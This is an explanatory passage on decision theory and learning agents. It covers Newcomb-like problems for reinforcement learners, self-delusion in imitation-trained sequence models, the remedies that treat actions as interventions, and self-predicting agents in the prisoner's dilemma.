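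The solution is for the agent to remember the forecast and forget the override. The environment sometimes makes the agent leave its umbrella at home in the rain, so it then has statistics for that case too. But it doesn't know which override codes correspond to rain. It tries every way of matching them with the ordinary codes, and adopts the matching that would have earned it the most on average by its initial statistics. This relies on another counterfactual, which was the weakness of Drescher's metacircular theory, but here the agent can calculate what it would have earned by running a program on different inputs.

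This kind of agent gets the highest payoff possible in the test. When there is no override and ε is one in 10,000, its estimate for the action taken is within 4 percent of the maximum payoff at least 99 percent of the time. The result is limited to problems in which the payoff doesn't depend on whether the action was an experiment. If the test included Troll Bridge, the agent would avoid crossing. It also doesn't pay in counterfactual mugging.

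### Reinforcement learners and predictors

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take, relies heavily on exploration. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues worked out what common learners do when rewards depend on their policy as well as on their actions. One of their examples is a self-driving car that decides at random each day whether to drive carefully or aggressively. Other drivers don't know which it has chosen, so the car may correctly learn that careful driving is worth the extra time. Once many careful cars are on the road, people learn that they can cut in front of these cars, and careful driving becomes slower than it was in the car's random trials.

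The learners in the study keep a running estimate of the reward for each action, mostly take the action with the highest estimate, and explore less and less over time. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the learner's probability *p* of taking one box but not what it will do in a given round. The opaque box is worth 10 and is full with probability *p*, and the transparent box is worth 5. The expected rewards are:

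- one box: 10*p*
- both boxes: 10*p* + 5
- the policy as a whole: *p* × 10*p* + (1 − *p*)(10*p* + 5) = 5 + 5*p*

Taking one box every time is the best policy and earns 10. But for any fixed *p*, taking both boxes earns 5 more, so the learner moves toward taking both and ends up with 5. This happens only because the predictor can't foresee random choices. If it forecast each action with some fixed accuracy, the reward would depend only on the action, and this would be an ordinary reinforcement learning problem.

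Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner settles on a policy, the policy must be ratifiable, meaning that no action would do better than the ones it takes *given that it has that policy*. If another action did better, the learner would eventually discover this by exploring and would change its policy. Taking one box is not ratifiable, so a learner that keeps exploring can't settle on it. One that stops exploring can, because it no longer finds out that taking both boxes pays more. Forced exploration therefore keeps the agent from settling for the five-dollar bill, but it also makes the agent lose the larger prize in Newcomb's problem.

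A ratifiable policy always exists if rewards change smoothly with the policy, but the learner may never reach it. In the Death in Damascus problem, Death predicts the learner's policy and goes to the city where he expects to find it. The only ratifiable policy is to choose between Damascus and Aleppo by flipping a fair coin, which is also the best policy. A learner that always favors the city with the higher estimate can't do this, so it never settles. Learners that choose more evenly when their estimates are close can do better. In a version where meeting Death in Aleppo is only half as bad, they reliably learned to go there two thirds of the time, as long as they became decisive slowly enough.

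Even these learners can fail. Bell and colleagues built a problem with three actions in which the only ratifiable policy is to mix them evenly, but a learner close to that policy tends to move away from it. They also tested rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that uses the same probabilities as the learner, with 1 for a win and −10 for a loss. Always playing rock would draw every game and earn 0, the best possible reward. But a learner that usually plays rock finds that paper wins, so it switches to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock. In the experiments, these cycles kept getting longer. Bell and colleagues suspect that the learners never settle, but couldn't prove it.

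A learner can avoid this problem by learning the value of whole policies instead of actions. In Newcomb's problem, a learner that tried each policy for long enough to be predicted would find that taking one box earns 10 and taking both earns 5. Bell and colleagues mention this approach but leave open how practical it is, since there are usually far more policies than actions.

Oesterheld, who worked on that study, later developed a different standard with Demski and Vincent Conitzer. According to *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), a rational learner with limited computing power must repeatedly test each hypothesis in some large class and follow those whose predictions of high rewards come true. In the choice between the two bills, the hypothesis that taking the ten yields ten dollars predicts a higher reward than any accurate hypothesis about the five, and the prediction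 comes true whenever the agent tests it. The ten would win this comparison despite the rich trader's low estimate.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a learner that chooses the best policy in Newcomb's problem. It uses infra-Bayesianism, a theory for agents whose hypotheses are each too simple to describe the world exactly. When the agent has no basis for assigning probabilities to several hypotheses, it scores each policy by the worst result any of them predicts and chooses the policy with the best score. When an observation rules out some possible histories, the agent also records what its policy would have earned in them, so that its later choices stay consistent with the plan it would have made at the start. An ordinary Bayesian update discards those histories, so an agent that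 chooses only by its updated beliefs ignores what its policy would have earned in them.

The program is a proof of concept for simple problems with a few possible outcomes. Judging by the worst case can also keep an agent from learning what its options are worth. If the agent has never taken the ten-dollar bill, and one of its hypotheses is that the bill is worthless, the worst case for taking it is zero dollars. Without some reason to experiment, the agent takes the five-dollar bill instead.

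## Sequence models that read their own actions as an expert's

Because random exploration can use a lot of resources, engineers often train a model on records of an expert's actions. The model learns to predict the expert's next action, then does what it predicts. This can produce a mistake much like Drescher's inference. After the model acts, it treats its own action as the expert's and infers that the action was probably right.

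*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes. One holds a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either. The expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model trained only on her choices and their results learns that she opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. When the model has to choose, it picks a box at random and then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside.

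The expert doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose that she picks correctly 90 percent of the time. Then:

P(prize in box 1 | expert picks box 1) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

After its own uninformed pick, the model does the same calculation and is 90 percent confident that it chose the box with the prize, when it should be 50 percent confident. If the prize is worth $100 and somebody offers the model $60 for the unopened box, it refuses because it values the box at $90, although the box is worth $50 on average.

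Surgery corrects the mistake by deleting the arrow from the prize's location to the pick. The probability that the prize is in box 1, given do(pick box 1), then stays at 0.5. The model can learn where the prize is from opening the box, but not from having picked it. The pedestrian who trusted her record made a similar mistake, because her 99 percent came from crossings where she had looked at the traffic.

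### Why failure can increase confidence

With two boxes, the model finds out what is inside as soon as it opens one, but in a longer task its mistake can persist despite a lot of contrary evidence. Ortega and colleagues tested imitation on a five-armed slot machine. The best arm pays out 75 percent of the time and each of the others 25 percent. The expert pulls the best arm 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent. The imitator knows these figures, but not which arm is best.

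Suppose the imitator pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. It compares the hypothesis that arm 3 is best with the hypothesis that arm 1 is:

- The expert would pull arm 3 with probability 0.6 if it were best and 0.1 if arm 1 were. Treated as the expert's, the pull multiplies the odds in favor of arm 3 by 6.
- Arm 3 pays nothing 25 percent of the time if it is best and 75 percent if it isn't. The failure divides the odds by 3.

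Together, the pull and its failure double the odds, so the imitator becomes more confident in arm 3 each time arm 3 fails. One failed pull raises its confidence from 20 percent to 33 percent. Counting only the failure would have lowered it to about 8 percent.

Ortega and colleagues ran each kind of imitator three times, for 20 rounds a run. The imitator that treated its own pulls as the expert's settled on a wrong arm in two of its three runs. In one of these, it pulled arm 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds and won only five times. The imitator that treated its own pulls as interventions ended up mostly pulling the best arm in all three runs.

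Six short runs are only a demonstration, but Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, studied a similar problem with 100 trials per setting and 2,000 rounds per trial. When imitation failed, the learner chose an arm at random and kept pulling it, so it was right in about one trial in five. A small change in the expert's error rate or the reliability of the feedback could determine whether imitation succeeded. The odds above suggest why. If a failure after a pull divided the odds by 19 instead of 3, it would outweigh the factor of 6 from the pull itself, and the imitator would abandon a bad arm. A more skilled expert makes the problem worse, because the imitator then gives more weight to its own pulls.

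The same can happen when a language model writes text. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that says cheeseburgers are on the menu, accepts a correction to tacos, and says cheeseburgers again when the customer repeats the question. People who write down what is on a menu usually know, so the statement is good evidence in human text, but it is no evidence when the model has guessed it. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that guesses that someone called Maxwell wrote a research paper, then reads its own guess as information and builds on it. These are illustrations, and the experiments in both papers used much simpler tasks. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small wherever the model's observations reveal most of what the expert knew.

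### Training on the model's own picks

Their remedy is to let the model act during training while the expert watches. For the two boxes, training goes like this:

1. The trainer tells the expert where the prize is, but not the model.
2. The model predicts which box the expert would open, then picks a box at random using the predicted probabilities.
3. The expert says which box she would have opened, and training raises the probability that the model gives to her answer.
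4. The model opens the box that *it* picked, and training improves its prediction of what it finds.

The model picks without knowing where the prize is, so it finds the prize half the time, and the last step teaches it to expect 50 percent. Ortega and colleagues show that a sufficiently flexible model trained this way learns to treat its past actions as interventions. They call step 3 "counterfactual teaching", but the counterfactual is only about what the expert would have done, which the trainer can find out by asking her.

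Recordings of the expert can't replace her. If the model pulls an arm that the recorded expert didn't, the recording doesn't show what that arm would have paid. Switching to a recording where she did pull it doesn't help, because a different arm may have been best on the day of that recording. More recordings don't solve this problem, which Ortega and colleagues left open. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that in some cases such recordings are useless for imitation without further information.

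Practice can help even when no expert is available. Swamy and colleagues prove that a learner that practices in the environment can eventually do about as well as the expert, if its observations reveal the hidden fact and it can recover from early mistakes. Douglas and colleagues show that retraining a model on its own actions removes the delusion. Ortega and colleagues warn that adding a model's own text to its training data would only confirm its errors, but that text, unlike the retraining data, doesn't include the results of the model's actions. A record that the model said the prize was in box 1 can't correct its error unless the record also shows that it picked box 1 and found a frog.

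Researchers were still working on hidden causes in imitation learning in 2026. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) discusses a driving model that learns from an expert who brakes for hazards. Braking turns on the brake light, so the model wrongly learns to brake whenever the light is on. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026), a gust of wind affects both a compass and the expert's steering, and the imitator wrongly learns to steer by the compass. The imitator can make that error without misreading its own actions, so correcting how it treats those actions would not be enough.

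### Mistaking who is acting

A model can also treat its action as evidence about what kind of agent it is. Douglas and colleagues use a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Choosing three diamonds earns a reward of 1. Starting with a heart earns 1 half the time, whatever follows. Every other sequence earns nothing, so the best plan is to choose diamonds every time.

Suppose a model learns from players who choose at random. Those who start with a diamond win a quarter of the time, and those who start with a heart win half the time. If an engineer asks the model to act like a winner, it starts with a diamond with probability:

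(0.5 × 0.25) / (0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 1/3

Yet if the model started with a diamond, it would always win, because every winner who started that way chose two more diamonds. It avoids the best opening because the players it learned from usually wasted it. Demski's chess player reasoned similarly about her queen.

Retraining on the model's own games corrects this gradually. In those games, starting with a diamond always wins and starting with a heart wins half the time, so each round of retraining doubles the odds that the model starts with a diamond. The probability rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to the best policy in the limit.

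### Agents that predict themselves

Treating actions as interventions is the wrong remedy if the agent's way of deciding affects something else in the world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents designed to treat their own actions as evidence. Each agent predicts what it will observe and what it will do. Each of its hypotheses, called a "universe", describes the agent and its surroundings together.

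Self-prediction is useful when other agents also make predictions. To predict them, an agent needs some idea of what they expect it to do. If they resemble it, its own choice is also evidence about theirs. To evaluate an action, the agent supposes that it takes it, gives more weight to the universes where it would do so, and calculates the expected reward. After acting, it updates its beliefs on both the action and the result.

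Two agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Each agent cares only about the current round and thinks the other may be an exact copy of itself. If the other is a copy, cooperating earns 2 instead of 1. If it isn't, defecting earns 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other does. So an agent cooperates when it thinks the other is more likely than not to be a copy.

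Suppose that two copies start out 30 percent confident that they are copies, and that an unrelated player would match each of their first few moves half the time. Both defect in the first round. Since their moves match, their confidence rises to:

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 46 percent

They defect again, and the probability they assign to being copies rises to 63 percent. From the third round on, they cooperate. If they had expected unrelated players to defect almost always, matching moves would have been weak evidence that they were copies, and they might have defected forever. Meulemans and colleagues argue that agents should take the possibility of copies seriously from the start, because a universe with two copies of one program is simpler to describe than one with two different programs.

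### Actions the agent does not expect to take

An agent that predicts itself well will become nearly certain of its next action, which brings back the danger of dividing by zero. Meulemans and colleagues therefore require a "grain of uncertainty": the agent must give every possible history some positive probability. Including one universe where everything happens at random among those the agent considers is enough. An agent that expects to take the five-dollar bill can then calculate what to expect from taking the ten.

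The calculation may not give a sensible answer. Suppose that among the universes where the agent takes the ten, it gives 90 percent of the weight to those where the bill is worthless. It then values the ten at 0.1 × 10 = 1 dollar, so it takes the five and never discovers its mistake. Meulemans and colleagues call such beliefs dogmatic. They point out that treating actions as evidence may make the problem worse, because an agent can interpret any departure from its habits as a sign that it lives in a bad universe. The agent in the cosmic-ray example made much the same mistake.

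For agents that have become completely certain, they define the missing probabilities as limits, much as COEDT does. In a single prisoner's dilemma, an agent might believe that both players cooperate with probability 1 − ε and both defect with probability ε. However small ε is, the agent expects the other player to defect if it defects, so it prefers to cooperate. If it instead gave probability ε to defecting while the other cooperates, it would expect a payoff of 3 from defecting and would prefer to defect. Both sets of beliefs approach certainty that both players cooperate as ε shrinks, so certainty about what will happen doesn't determine what the agent should expect from the other action.

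Their main convergence theorem is that if an agent gives some positive probability to the true universe, including itself, its predictions come to match that universe. If it played the two-box game repeatedly with fresh boxes, it would learn that its own picks are right half the time, and it would lose the delusion without surgery. They also prove that in repeated games such agents approach a state in which each acts optimally given its beliefs, and those beliefs nearly match what happens.

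The theorem doesn't guarantee good beliefs about actions the agent never takes. Meulemans and colleagues prove that in general environments, any deterministic policies, however bad, look best under some beliefs that experience never contradicts. Forced exploration could expose such beliefs, but it could also disable the agent, and the researchers leave finding a safe method to future work. They also construct a broad set of universes that contains the agents themselves, but the construction requires all the agents to share an oracle that no computer could implement.

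### How far the comparison goes

Ortega and colleagues don't mention logical counterfactuals, and their model's delusion resembles Drescher's inference only in form. Their model picks at random and could pick either box. It makes its mistake after acting, so it doesn't have to imagine its program returning something it can't return. Surgery on the action is enough to correct the mistake because the prize's location doesn't depend on how the model decides. It would not be enough if a predictor had placed the prize by running the model's program, as in Newcomb's problem.

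Meulemans and colleagues present their agents as achieving much of what functional decision theory aims for without logical counterfactuals. The agent reasons about which universe it is in, and some of the candidates contain a different program, so it doesn't have to suppose that its own program returns a different output. This is close to Kocurek's *de dicto* reading of "my algorithm", and it works as long as the agent remains uncertain about what it is. An agent that had read its code and proved that it takes the five could remain even slightly uncertain only by doubting the proof or doubting that the code was its own.
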